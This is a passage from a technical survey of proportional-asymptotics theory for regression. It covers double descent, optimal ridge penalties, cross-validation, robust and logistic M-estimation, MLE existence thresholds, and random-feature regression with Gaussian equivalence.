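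In the limit, the error depends on the sample size only through d/n. When this ratio is small, the error is close to σ²d/n, so doubling the sample about halves it. At a fixed ratio it does not shrink at all. Fitting 500 inputs to 1,000 samples and 500,000 inputs to 1,000,000 samples both give an excess error of about σ². To bring the excess error down to ε, least squares needs about

n = d(1 + σ²/ε)

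samples, which is 11 per input for ε = σ²/10 and 101 per input for ε = σ²/100. Close to the threshold, additional data help much more than the classical rate suggests. With 900 inputs, doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the error from 9.1 to 0.82.

### Training inputs and new inputs

The classical value σ²d/n is exactly the average over the noise of the error at the training inputs, since the mean squared difference between the fitted and true regression functions there is ‖Xβ̂ − Xβ‖²/n, which averages to σ²Tr[Σ̂Σ̂⁻¹]/n = σ²d/n. For new inputs, Σ replaces the first Σ̂ in the trace. The coefficient errors are largest in the directions where the training inputs vary least. At the training inputs, the low sample variance in these directions exactly offsets the large coefficient errors, but the variance of new inputs there is determined by Σ and need not be as low.

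For d = 900, the error is therefore 0.9 at the training inputs and 9.1 at new ones. The residuals understate the error at new inputs even more. Their average square is σ²(1 − d/n) = 0.1, whereas the expected squared error in predicting a new response, including its noise, is about 10.1.

The error at the training inputs is σ² min(γ, 1), whatever the value of β. It equals σ² when d exceeds n because the fitted values then equal the responses. Hastie and colleagues point out that much of classical regression theory, including the theory of effective degrees of freedom, concerns this error, although the error at new inputs usually matters more in practice.

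### The peak and the second descent

For d > n and identity covariance, λ* approaches γ − 1 as λ goes to zero, and D/n approaches 1/γ. The factor 1/(1 − D/n) is then γ/(γ − 1). Substituting these values, with r² = ‖β‖² for the squared signal length, gives the excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator:

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The bias is the fraction 1 − n/d of r² that is lost when the interpolator projects β onto the span of the training inputs.

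With identity covariance, the variance on both sides of the threshold is σ²/n times the sum of 1/s_j over the nonzero eigenvalues s_j of Σ̂. The error peaks near d = n because some of these eigenvalues are close to zero. At γ = 0.9, the smallest is about 0.0026, so the corresponding direction contributes nearly 400 times as much to the variance as it would if its sample variance were 1.

Past the threshold, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂ moves away from zero again. It is about (√γ − 1)², which reaches 1 at γ = 4. This happens because XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and XXᵀ/d has the distribution of a sample covariance of d samples in n dimensions, at least for inputs with independent, identically distributed coordinates. Replacing γ with 1/γ in σ²γ/(1 − γ) therefore gives the variance past the threshold, σ²/(γ − 1), which falls as γ grows. Hastie and colleagues also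 explain this fall through the length of the coefficient vector. With more columns in X, a shorter vector can reproduce the same responses, so fitting the noise adds less error.

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues gave the name double descent to error curves that fall a second time after peaking at the interpolation threshold. In the linear model with identity covariance, the second descent comes entirely from the variance, since the bias rises with γ.

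Whether interpolation is useful depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S = r²/σ². Predicting zero for every input has an excess error of r². If S ≤ 1, the minimum-norm interpolator is worse than this at every γ > 1. If S > 1, it is better once γ exceeds S/(S − 1), and its error has a local minimum of σ²(2√S − 1) at γ = √S/(√S − 1). The lowest error overall is still at γ close to zero.

Because r² stays constant in these formulas, they are easiest to read as describing a fixed problem with a varying number of samples. For d = 500, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the error of the minimum-norm interpolator has a local minimum of 3.47 at 276 samples. At 450 samples the error is 9.5, so collecting 63% more data and still using this interpolator would nearly triple the error.

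Hastie and colleagues checked the formulas by simulating normal inputs with n = 200, σ² = 1 and r² between 1 and 5. The simulated errors lie close to the limiting curves even at this modest size, and in the 2019 version of their paper they called the agreement striking. The agreement is weakest near the peak, and at d = 180 the exact mean is 180/19 ≈ 9.5, compared with a limit of 9.

### The best ridge penalty

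A positive penalty removes the peak. For identity covariance, write t = 1 + λ*. The excess error of ridge regression is then

(r²(t − 1)² + σ²γ)/(t² − γ).

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives r²(t − 1)(t − γ) = σ²γt. For identity covariance, the equation for λ* reads λ = (t − 1)(t − γ)/t. Combining the two gives the best penalty,

λ = γσ²/r².

At the minimum, the ratio above equals the ratio of the derivatives of its numerator and denominator. The tuned excess error is therefore r²(t − 1)/t, or

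r²λ*/(1 + λ*).

For γ = σ² = r² = 1, the best penalty is 1, and λ* is the positive solution of (λ*)² − λ* − 1 = 0, which is (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.62. The excess error is then 0.62. At this ratio, the excess error of unpenalised least squares diverges, and predicting zero gives an excess error of 1.

For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| d/n | Bias, no penalty | Variance, no penalty | Excess error, no penalty | Best penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
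|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0 | diverges | diverges | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.40 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 1.00 | 4.19 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 2.00 | 4.59 |

The penalty makes a large difference near the threshold γ = 1 and almost none far from it. As the signal strength r² grows with σ² fixed, the tuned error approaches the least-squares value σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, grows like rσ if γ = 1, and grows like r²(1 − 1/γ) if γ > 1.

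A Bayesian argument gives the same penalty. Suppose the coefficients are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance r²/d, and the noise is normal. The posterior mean of β is then the ridge estimate with nλ = dσ²/r², and no other estimator has a smaller average error under this distribution. In the example with γ = σ² = r² = 1, every method therefore has an average excess error of at least about 0.62 for large n and d, so replacing ridge regression with another method would not remove the constant error at a fixed ratio. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that this setting particularly favours ridge regression.

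The Bayesian argument does not require identity covariance. For random coefficients with no preferred direction, the average bias is λ²(r²/d)Tr[ΣR²], which equals (σ²/n)λTr[ΣR²] at the best penalty. The variance is (σ²/n)(Tr[ΣR] − λTr[ΣR²]), so its second term cancels the bias and the two add up to σ²Tr[ΣR]/n, which is close to σ²(λ*/λ − 1). The covariance affects the tuned error through λ*, but it does not affect the best penalty.

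Lee Dicker calculated the limiting error of ridge regression for normal inputs with identity covariance. According to Hastie and colleagues, Dobriban and Wager then extended the calculation to inputs x = Σ^(1/2)z, where z has independent entries with bounded twelfth moments. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) find it remarkable that the best penalty in Dobriban and Wager's setting does not depend on Σ, even though the minimal error generally has no closed form.

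### More data with a tuned penalty

In the table, the tuned error rises steadily with d/n, so with the right penalty more data never hurt. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved this at every finite n and d for normal inputs with identity covariance. They first show that the tuned expected excess error is the mean of

Σ_j σ²/(e_j + dσ²/r²),

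where e₁, …, e_d are the eigenvalues of XᵀX. A new sample x adds the matrix xxᵀ to XᵀX, which cannot lower any eigenvalue. The constant dσ²/r² is the best value of nλ and does not depend on n. Every term in the sum therefore falls or stays the same. The result holds for each fixed β, and the error also never rises with n if one fixes nλ at any value above the best one. In their example with d = 500, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the best nλ is 125 for every sample size.

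Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the result also holds for normal inputs with a general covariance. Patil and Du (2023) proved in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* that, under proportional asymptotics, the tuned error rises with the aspect ratio for general covariances, without assuming a linear model. They require that the signal, the noise and the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of Σ stay the same as γ varies.

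Their proof uses a different estimator, the average of the minimum-norm interpolators fitted to all subsets of k training samples. In the limit, this average has the same error as ridge regression on all n samples if the interpolator on k samples has the same λ* as the ridge estimate. For identity covariance, this means k = d/(1 + λ*). In the example with γ = σ² = r² = 1, averaging interpolators fitted to random subsets that each contain 38% of the data matches the error of tuned ridge regression.

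At a fixed ratio d/k, the averaged estimator's error rises with d/n, because there are fewer subsamples to average over in a smaller data set. A larger d/n also leaves fewer possible values of d/k, since k cannot exceed n. The smallest achievable error must therefore rise with d/n, and so must the error of tuned ridge regression. Patil and colleagues extend this result to new inputs from a different distribution than the training inputs. They also prove a partial converse, that the error can fail to be monotone in d/n if the penalty is suboptimal.

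Tuning does not guarantee monotonicity for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample, with non-normal inputs and noise whose variance depends on the input, in which an additional sample can increase the error of tuned ridge regression.

### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

The best penalty depends on σ² and r², which are usually unknown. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the error for each penalty by predicting every response from a fit to the other n − 1 samples. It doesn't require n separate fits. By the rank-one formula, the prediction error for the omitted sample is

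(y_i − x_iᵀβ̂_λ)/(1 − x_iᵀRx_i/n),

where β̂_λ and R use all the data. Since x_iᵀRx_i/n is close to q/(1 + q), the denominator is close to λ/λ*. Leaving each sample out therefore multiplies the mean squared residual by about (λ*/λ)². In the example with γ = σ² = r² = 1 and λ = 1, the mean squared residual is 0.62. Multiplying by 1.62² ≈ 2.62 gives 1.62, which is the noise variance of 1 plus the excess error of 0.62.

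Hastie and colleagues proved that this estimate converges to the true prediction error when the inputs have identity covariance and the coefficients are random with no preferred direction. The convergence is uniform over any range of penalties bounded away from zero and infinity. So if the range contains the best penalty, choosing the penalty with the smallest cross-validation error achieves the same limiting error. The same holds for generalised cross-validation, which replaces the individual values x_iᵀRx_i/n with their average. Later work removed the assumption of random coefficients.

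For minimum-norm interpolation, the residuals and the denominators are both zero. Taking the limit as λ goes to zero gives a usable formula, in which the error for the omitted sample i is

[(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]_i / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_ii.

Leaving out one sample hardly changes d/n, but leaving out a fixed fraction increases it. Five-fold cross-validation fits the model to 80% of the data, so at γ = 0.5 it measures the error at a ratio of 0.625. For least squares, the excess error there is 1.67σ² instead of σ². Five-fold cross-validation can still be useful for choosing a method, but it overstates the error of the final fit.

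### Correlated inputs

Below the threshold, correlation between the inputs has no effect on the excess error of least squares. Above it, the error of the minimum-norm interpolator depends on the eigenvalues of Σ and on how β aligns with the eigenvectors of Σ.

If every input has variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, and the coefficients are random with no preferred direction, Hastie and colleagues find the limit

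r²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

When every pair of inputs has correlation ρ, the bias is 1 − ρ times its value for uncorrelated inputs, while the variance is the same. This is because the inputs have variance about ρd along one direction, which we can estimate almost perfectly from the sample, and variance 1 − ρ along all others. When inputs i and j instead have correlation ρ^|i−j|, a larger ρ lowers the bias but raises the variance.

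The earlier example with d = 2n, where half of the directions have variance 1, the other half have variance 0.01 and λ* = 0.1, shows how the orientation of β affects the error. Here D/n is about 0.835, so the factor 1/(1 − D/n) is 6.05 and the variance is 5.05σ². The variance is this large because the high-variance directions dominate the fit and there are exactly as many of them as samples, so the regression behaves as if it were close to the interpolation threshold. If β lies entirely in the high-variance directions, the bias is only 0.05r². For identity covariance at the same ratio, the bias is 0.5r² and the variance is σ², so the aligned case has lower total error only if r² exceeds 9σ². If β lies entirely in the low-variance directions, the bias is again 0.05r², but this is five times the error of predicting zero.

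Hastie and colleagues study a more natural case of alignment. The response depends linearly on a few hidden variables, and each of the d inputs is a noisy linear measurement of them. In their calculations with 20 hidden variables and 400 samples, the interpolator's error falls as γ increases beyond 1 and is lowest for very large γ. Each new input adds information about the same hidden variables, and the measurement noise averages out. At large γ, the best penalty approaches zero, even when the responses are noisy.

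The measurement noise acts as a ridge penalty because independent noise in the inputs adds approximately a multiple of the identity to the matrix XXᵀ/n, as an explicit penalty does. Hastie and colleagues credit this explanation to Webb and Bishop. "Other growth rates and dimension-free formulas" covers cases in which the error of interpolation goes to zero.

The best penalty can be negative. Above the threshold, λ* is positive at λ = 0, and if this already shrinks the important coefficients too much, only a negative λ can reduce the shrinkage. The ridge formula still works for negative λ as long as −λ stays below the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂. Kobak and colleagues observed negative best penalties on real data before the theory explained them. Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty is always positive if d < n and new inputs come from the same distribution as the training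 data. If d > n, it can be negative when β is sufficiently aligned with the high-variance directions and the noise is low enough. When the distribution changes between training and use, a negative penalty can be best even if d < n or the training inputs have identity covariance.

### Inputs missing from the model

So far, the model has contained every input that affects the response. In practice, analysts often add inputs because the existing ones miss part of the signal. Hastie and colleagues model this by letting the response depend on many independent inputs with variance 1, of which the regression uses only d. Let r² be the squared length of the full coefficient vector and κ the fraction of r² due to the observed inputs. The missing inputs act as additional noise, so the earlier formulas apply with signal r²κ and noise variance σ² + r²(1 − κ). The error also includes an added term r²(1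 − κ), the part of the signal that the observed inputs cannot explain.

Adding inputs at a fixed n now has a benefit that can outweigh the rising bias. In one of their examples, r² = 5, σ² = 1 and the missing fraction 1 − κ is (1 + γ)^(−1.5). Evaluating the formulas gives:

| | d/n with the lowest error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, d < n | about 0.1 | 4.93 |
| Minimum-norm interpolation, d > n | about 3.5 | 4.33 |
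| Tuned ridge regression, any d | about 1.1 | 3.67 |

With 200 samples, the unpenalised estimate would do better with 700 inputs than with any number below 200. The gain is modest, because predicting zero already gives an error of 5. The tuned ridge estimate does better than both when it uses about 200 inputs, which is where the unpenalised estimate is at its worst. Hastie and colleagues conclude that the advice for choosing the number of inputs is opposite with and without a tuned penalty.

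In this example, the error of tuned ridge regression rises again beyond γ ≈ 1.1, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues prove for a similar model that a larger d never increases the tuned error. The results differ because of how much signal each added input carries. Nakkiran and colleagues use a random d-dimensional projection of a larger normal input vector, so each new dimension carries the same share of the signal on average. In the example of Hastie and colleagues, later inputs carry less and less signal but have the same variance as the earlier ones. The ridge penalty applies equally to all coefficients, and eventually estimating another weak coefficient adds more error to the prediction than including it removes.

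## Logistic and robust regression

The error formulas for ridge regression start from an explicit expression for β̂. Most other estimators have none. An M-estimator is the coefficient vector b that minimises a total loss

L(y₁ − x₁ᵀb) + … + L(y_n − x_nᵀb)

for some convex function L. Taking L(e) = e²/2 gives least squares, and L(e) = |e| gives least absolute deviations. Huber's loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of outliers. Logistic regression minimises a similar sum for responses that are 0 or 1. The leave-one-out argument still works without a formula for β̂, because it uses only the equation that holds at the minimum.

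### Leaving one sample out of a general fit

Suppose that Σ = I and that L is smooth, with slope L′ and curvature L″. Let e_j be the residuals of the full fit. At the minimum, the vectors x_j L′(e_j) sum to zero. Now fit the model without sample i and let ẽ_j be the resulting residuals, including the error ẽ_i in predicting the omitted response. Adding sample i back shifts the coefficients by a small vector η. Each of the other residuals changes by only x_jᵀη, so L′(e_j) ≈ L′(ẽ_j) − L″(ẽ_j)x_jᵀη. Substituting this into the condition at the minimum gives

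η ≈ (1/n) S_i⁻¹x_i L′(e_i), where S_i = (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} L″(ẽ_j) x_j x_jᵀ.

The matrix S_i is a sample covariance that weights each sample by the curvature of the loss at its residual. Since e_i = ẽ_i − x_iᵀη,

e_i + c_i L′(e_i) ≈ ẽ_i, where c_i = x_iᵀS_i⁻¹x_i/n.

Since S_i does not depend on x_i, c_i is close to Tr S_i⁻¹/n by the Hanson–Wright inequality, and all the c_i are close to a single number c. Each residual is therefore approximately P(ẽ_i), where P is the proximal map of the loss and P(v) is the solution e of e + cL′(e) = v. For squared loss, P(v) = v/(1 + c), and c corresponds to q in the resolvent argument. For absolute loss, P moves v towards zero by c and stops at zero.

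The left-out residual ẽ_i is the noise ε_i minus the inner product of x_i with the coefficient error. As x_i is independent of the fit that omits it, this inner product is approximately normal. Its variance τ² is the squared length of the coefficient error, which for Σ = I is the excess error. So ẽ_i behaves like v = ε + τZ with Z standard normal, and τ and c solve

E[P′(v)] = 1 − γ,

E[(v − P(v))²] = γτ².

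The first equation comes from tr(S⁻¹S) = d, where S includes all n samples. By the rank-one formula, sample i contributes cL″(e_i)/(1 + cL″(e_i)) = 1 − P′(ẽ_i) to this trace. The second comes from leaving out one input variable, j. The error in its coefficient is approximately (c/d) Σ_i x_ij L′(e_i), where x_ij is the variable's value in sample i and the residuals e_i come from the fit without it. Summing the d squared errors gives τ² = c²E[L′(e)²]/γ, where cL′(e) = v − P(v). For squared loss, the solution is τ² = σ²γ/(1 − γ), as before.

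El Karoui and four co-authors first found these equations by a heuristic argument of this kind. El Karoui (2013) then proved them for smooth losses with a ridge penalty in *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators*. The penalty adds a term λc to the right-hand side of the first equation. The inputs must have independent coordinates with strong concentration but need not be normally distributed. The approximation of the residuals is accurate to order 1/√n, up to logarithms. Letting the penalty go to zero requires further assumptions on the loss.

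### Two other routes to the same equations

Gaussian min-max comparison applies to problems that minimise over a vector w and maximise over a vector u an expression of the form uᵀGw + Q(u, w), where G is a matrix of independent standard normal variables and Q is convex in w and concave in u. Regression has this form because any convex loss is a maximum of linear functions of the residual. The comparison replaces uᵀGw with ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw, where g and h are independent normal vectors. This gives a simpler problem whose optimal value is close to that of the original. In the simpler problem we can optimise over directions by hand, which leaves a few scalars such as the length of the coefficient error. If excluding lengths near τ raises its minimum by a fixed amount, then the error of the original estimator has length close to τ. The method depends on normal inputs, but *Universality of Regularized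 Regression Estimators in High Dimensions* (Han and Shen, 2022) extends its conclusions to matrices with independent non-normal entries. For penalised robust regression, the paper's results require slightly more than six finite moments of the entries and cover the Huber and absolute losses, which El Karoui's smoothness conditions exclude.

Approximate message passing uses the loss, the noise distribution, the ratio γ and a matrix of normal inputs to construct an iterative algorithm that updates the coefficients and residuals in turn. A correction term in each step cancels the dependence that builds up from reusing the same data, so that the adjusted residuals at step t behave like ε + τ_tZ. The values of τ_t follow a recursion known as state evolution. To obtain τ_{t+1}², one evaluates the left-hand side of the second equation at τ_t, with c chosen to satisfy the first equation, and divides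 by γ. If the algorithm converges to the M-estimator, which requires a separate proof, the limit of the recursion is the estimator's excess error. Donoho and Montanari applied this method to robust regression in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2013), a few weeks before El Karoui's proof.

### When least squares beats maximum likelihood

With d fixed, Huber showed that the best loss is the negative logarithm of the noise density, which gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. For double-exponential noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−|ε|), this is the absolute loss. Its excess error is then half that of least squares for large n. Yu (2013), in *Stability*, describes what El Karoui, Yu and co-authors found when they solved the two equations at a fixed ratio: least squares is better once d/n exceeds about 0.3. Solving the equations for noise variance 1 gives the following excess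 errors:

| d/n | Least squares | Least absolute deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The loss acts on ε + τZ, the sum of the noise and a normal estimation error. When d/n is small, the double-exponential noise ε dominates, which favours the absolute loss. As d/n grows, τZ grows and the sum becomes closer to normal, which favours the squared loss. The best loss lies between the two and depends on d/n and the noise distribution.

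Yu reports that the equations closely match simulations. Bean (2013), in *Advances in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 samples and also found that the ratio of the two errors rises from below 1 to above 1 as d/n increases. Yu's group found the same reversal near d/n = 0.3 when they combined double-exponential noise with inputs from a brain-imaging experiment. This result relies on the concentration of quadratic forms in the inputs, which Yu notes does not hold for fixed orthogonal designs.

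*Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (2016) points out that residuals no longer reveal the noise distribution, so the analyst may not notice that the loss is a poor choice. The residuals follow the distribution of P(ε + τZ). With absolute loss, for instance, the first equation implies that a fraction d/n of them are exactly zero. The residual bootstrap, which simulates new data sets by resampling the residuals, also fails at a fixed ratio. For normal inputs, individual coefficients still have approximately normal errors, with variance τ²/d when Σ = I, so confidence intervals are possible if one can estimate τ.

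### Noise with infinite variance

Robust losses keep their advantage when the noise has very heavy tails. The second equation can be written as γτ² = c²E[L′(e)²]. If the slope L′ is bounded, as for the Huber and absolute losses, the right-hand side is finite for any noise distribution. For squared loss, L′(e) = e, so it is infinite when the noise variance is infinite. Han and Shen's results for the Huber and absolute losses therefore do not require the noise to have any finite moments.

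*The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy* (Agiropoulos, 2026) applies the same distinction to penalised estimators under noise with a finite mean but infinite variance. With squared loss, the error diverges unless the penalty grows with the noise, in which case the estimate collapses to the point towards which the penalty shrinks it. The paper describes the losses that tolerate such noise as those that grow at least linearly, but squared loss also does this. The mechanism requires growth that is at most linear.

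*High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (2023) shows that Huber regression can be suboptimal at a fixed ratio when some responses have heavy-tailed contamination, even though its loss has a bounded slope and its tuning parameter is set to the best value. It also needs a penalty on the coefficients, unlike in the classical theory of Huber and Hampel. The analysis allows heavy-tailed inputs too (see "Data for which the Gaussian predictions fail").

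### Inflated coefficients in logistic regression

In logistic regression, the probability that y = 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀβ)), so xᵀβ is the log-odds. The leave-one-out argument now has a third unknown. For an input that was not used in the fit, the fitted log-odds behave like

xᵀβ̂ ≈ a xᵀβ + τZ,

where a measures the bias. The linear model has a = 1, because the residuals there do not depend on β. The additional equation comes from the condition at the minimum, which implies that the differences between fitted probabilities and responses, multiplied by xᵀβ, sum to zero over the training samples. The noise τZ makes the average fitted probability vary less steeply with xᵀβ, and larger coefficients are needed to restore the balance. Hence a exceeds 1.

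*A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) shows how large these effects are. Its main simulation has n = 4,000 samples and d = 800 independent normal inputs, with coefficients scaled so that xᵀβ has variance 5. About 95% of the true probabilities then lie between 0.011 and 0.989. The fitted coefficients scatter around 1.499 times their true values, as the three equations predict, even though many textbooks would consider five samples per input enough for the classical theory.

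The estimates also vary more than classical theory predicts. For inputs whose true coefficient is zero, their standard deviation is about 4.75, compared with 2.66 in the classical theory. R's standard errors for one such coefficient were below 4.5 in all 10,000 simulated data sets. In the same setting, a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 10.8% of the time, and a test at the 0.01% level does so nearly 14 times too often. Sur and Candès prove that the test statistic converges to a multiple of its classical chi-square limit. Dividing the statistic by this multiple corrects the test. In simulations with d/n = 0.1 and n = 4,000, the corrected rejection rate at the 5% level was 5.03%. The predictions were also accurate for inputs with values 0, 1 and 2, like those in genetic studies.

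The predicted probabilities are too extreme, both because a exceeds 1 and because the noise τZ is large. In the main simulation, τ² = 0.2 × 4.744² ≈ 4.5. For a new input with a true probability of exactly 1/2, the fitted probability is therefore below 0.1 or above 0.9 about 30% of the time. If the true probability is 0.8, the fitted one exceeds 0.99 about 12% of the time. Dividing the coefficients by 1.499 removes their bias but does not correct the probabilities, because the noise remains. Since xᵀβ and xᵀβ̂ are jointly normal, the mean true log-odds given the fitted ones are

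5a/(5a² + τ²) ≈ 0.48

times the fitted value. A well-calibrated prediction would therefore roughly halve the fitted log-odds.

### When the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist

As d/n increases, a grows without bound and the estimate eventually ceases to exist. This happens when a hyperplane separates the training samples with y = 1 from those with y = 0, because scaling up its coefficients then always increases the likelihood. If the responses are fair coin flips independent of the inputs, the threshold is d/n = 1/2, which matches Cover's capacity of 2d random labels for a linear classifier.

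Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, find the threshold for normal inputs when the responses do depend on them. Without an intercept in the true model, it is the minimum over t of

E[(tV − Z)₊²],

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero, Z is standard normal, and V is xᵀβ divided by its standard deviation, with its sign reversed if y = 0. Without signal, V is an independent standard normal variable, so tV − Z is symmetric with variance 1 + t². The expectation is (1 + t²)/2, which is smallest at t = 0 and gives 1/2. A signal makes the classes easier to separate and lowers the threshold. When xᵀβ has variance 5, as in the main simulation, the formula gives about 0.33, so with 4,000 samples the estimate stops existing at about 1,300 inputs.

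Unequal classes also lower the threshold, to 0.255 if 90% of responses are 1 regardless of the inputs. In simulations with n = 4,000, run 50 times at each ratio tested, the estimate always existed for d/n below 0.24 and never for d/n above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to many other models for binary responses and to elliptical inputs, a class that includes normal vectors with a random scale.

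Sur and Candès also use the threshold to estimate the variance of xᵀβ, which their corrections require. They fit the model to smaller and smaller random subsets until the two classes become separable. The value of d/n at which this happens identifies the variance.

### Penalised logistic regression with an intercept

A penalty can ensure that the estimate exists. One option is to fit ordinary logistic regression to softened responses, such as 0.95 and 0.05 in place of 1 and 0. This is a special case of the Diaconis–Ylvisaker penalty, and the estimate exists whenever the inputs, together with the intercept, have full rank. The general penalty can also pull the coefficients towards a prior guess instead of zero.

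Applied logistic regressions almost always include an intercept, but the original theory of Sur and Candès did not, and later work on maximum likelihood offered only a conjecture for the limit when the intercept is not negligible. In September 2026, *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* proved a limit for the penalised estimate with normal inputs and d < n. The fitted intercept converges to a fixed number that generally differs from the true intercept. The other fitted coefficients behave like a combination of the true coefficients and the prior guess, plus normal noise. The proof uses Gaussian min-max comparison and gives the limiting classification error, the correct calibration of the probabilities, and consistent estimators of the unknown quantities in the equations. The theorem does not cover the unpenalised estimate,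 and part of the proof for the corrected likelihood-ratio test is still missing.

### Estimating one linear combination of the coefficients

Often only one quantity matters, such as the effect of a single treatment or the prediction for a particular patient. Both have the form uᵀβ for a known unit vector u. For d < n, least squares estimates uᵀβ with a mean squared error of order 1/n when Σ is well conditioned, even though the total error over all d coefficients does not vanish. For d > n, ridge regression on average estimates uᵀΣ(Σ + λ*I)⁻¹β instead, and correcting this bias requires knowing Σ. In May 2026, Maleki and colleagues listed optimal inference for such low-dimensional quantities among the field's open directions.

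Lu (2026), in *Optimal Linear Functional Estimation for Proportionally High-Dimensional Linear Models*, determined the best possible rate that October. Suppose d/n stays above 1 and bounded, Σ is unknown with eigenvalues between two known positive bounds, and neither β nor Σ⁻¹ is sparse. The smallest worst-case mean squared error is then of order n^(−α), where α has an explicit formula and lies strictly between 0 and 1 unless the two bounds coincide. For d = 2n and bounds that differ by a factor of 10, α is about 0.44, so halving the typical error takes about 23 times as many samples, compared with four times at the classical rate. The exponent depends only logarithmically on d/n when both d/n and the ratio of the bounds are large, but it falls like the inverse square root of that ratio.

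Lu's estimator attains this rate by combining ridge-like estimates at many complex values of the effective regularisation λ*. Its weights make the shrinkage nearly cancel for every eigenvalue in the allowed range. Closer cancellation lowers the bias but amplifies the noise, and the best trade-off between the two determines α. Lu also proves that the estimator is asymptotically normal and gives a variance estimate for confidence intervals.

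## Random-feature regression

In the models so far, the number of fitted coefficients equals the input dimension d. Random-feature regression separates the two numbers. It computes N fixed nonlinear functions of the input, called features, and fits a linear model to them:

f(x) = a₁h(w₁ᵀx) + … + a_N h(w_Nᵀx).

The function h is the activation function, for example the ReLU, h(t) = max(t, 0). Each w_j is a unit vector in a random direction, chosen independently of the data. Only the coefficients a₁, …, a_N depend on the training samples, so the model is a two-layer neural network with an untrained first layer. The coefficients minimise

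(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + (λN/d)‖a‖²,

where the factor N/d makes the effect of λ comparable across different values of N. In the proportional regime, n, d and N all go to infinity with their ratios fixed.

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random features to reduce the computation that kernel methods require. Mei and Montanari (2020) use them to study double descent in *The generalization error of random features regression*. In linear regression on the raw inputs, adding a parameter also means adding an input variable, so one cannot study the two effects separately.

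### A linear part and a remainder

For normal inputs, w_jᵀx is a standard normal variable G. The straight line that best approximates h(G) in mean square is μ0 + μ1G, where

μ0 = E[h(G)] and μ1 = E[G h(G)].

The remainder h*(t) = h(t) − μ0 − μ1t has mean zero when t = G, is uncorrelated with G, and has variance

μ*² = E[h(G)²] − μ0² − μ1².

For the ReLU, these constants follow from the identity max(t, 0) = t/2 + |t|/2. The slope μ1 is 1/2, because |G| is uncorrelated with G. The constant μ0 is half the mean of |G|, about 0.40. The remainder, (|G| − E|G|)/2, has variance μ*² = (1 − 2/π)/4 ≈ 0.091, which is about 27% of the variance of a ReLU feature.

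The covariance of two features depends on the angle between their weight vectors. The variables w_jᵀx and w_kᵀx have correlation ρ = w_jᵀw_k, which is of order 1/√d because random directions are nearly orthogonal. The linear parts of the two features have covariance μ1²ρ. The covariance of the remainders is much smaller, at most μ*²ρ² in absolute value, which is of order 1/d. This bound follows from expanding h* in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under the normal distribution. The term of degree k contributes an amount proportional to ρᵏ, and h* has no terms of degree 0 or 1. For ReLU features with d = 1,000, a typical ρ is 0.032, so the covariance is about 0.008 for the linear parts and less than 0.0001 for the remainders.

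Covariances of order 1/√d add up across N features and change the eigenvalues of the feature covariance by an amount that does not vanish. Those of order 1/d are harmless. Mei and Montanari, whose inputs lie on the sphere of radius √d, prove that ignoring them has a negligible effect on the error. The remainders are also uncorrelated with every linear function of the input. The features therefore have nearly the same means and covariances as

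u_j = μ0 + μ1w_jᵀx + μ*z_j,

where the z_j are independent standard normal variables, drawn afresh for each sample. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that replacing h(w_jᵀx) with u_j leaves the limits of the training and test errors unchanged.

The equivalence treats the remainder h*(w_jᵀx) as noise, although it is a fixed function of the input. This is plausible because the regression has too few features to make use of the remainders. A quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients. A single remainder has a correlation of order 1/d with a typical quadratic function, so N of them together explain only a fraction of order N/d² of its variance. This fraction vanishes when N is proportional to d. Treating the remainders as noise gives the hidden-variable model of Hastie and colleagues from "Least squares and ridge regression", with the d inputs as hidden variables and the features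 as noisy linear measurements of them.

### Proving Gaussian equivalence

Matching means and covariances does not prove the equivalence, because the fitted coefficients depend on the features of all n samples. For ridge regression, Mei and Montanari calculated the limiting error with both kinds of feature and obtained the same formula. In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) proved the equivalence for other losses too, without calculating the limits.

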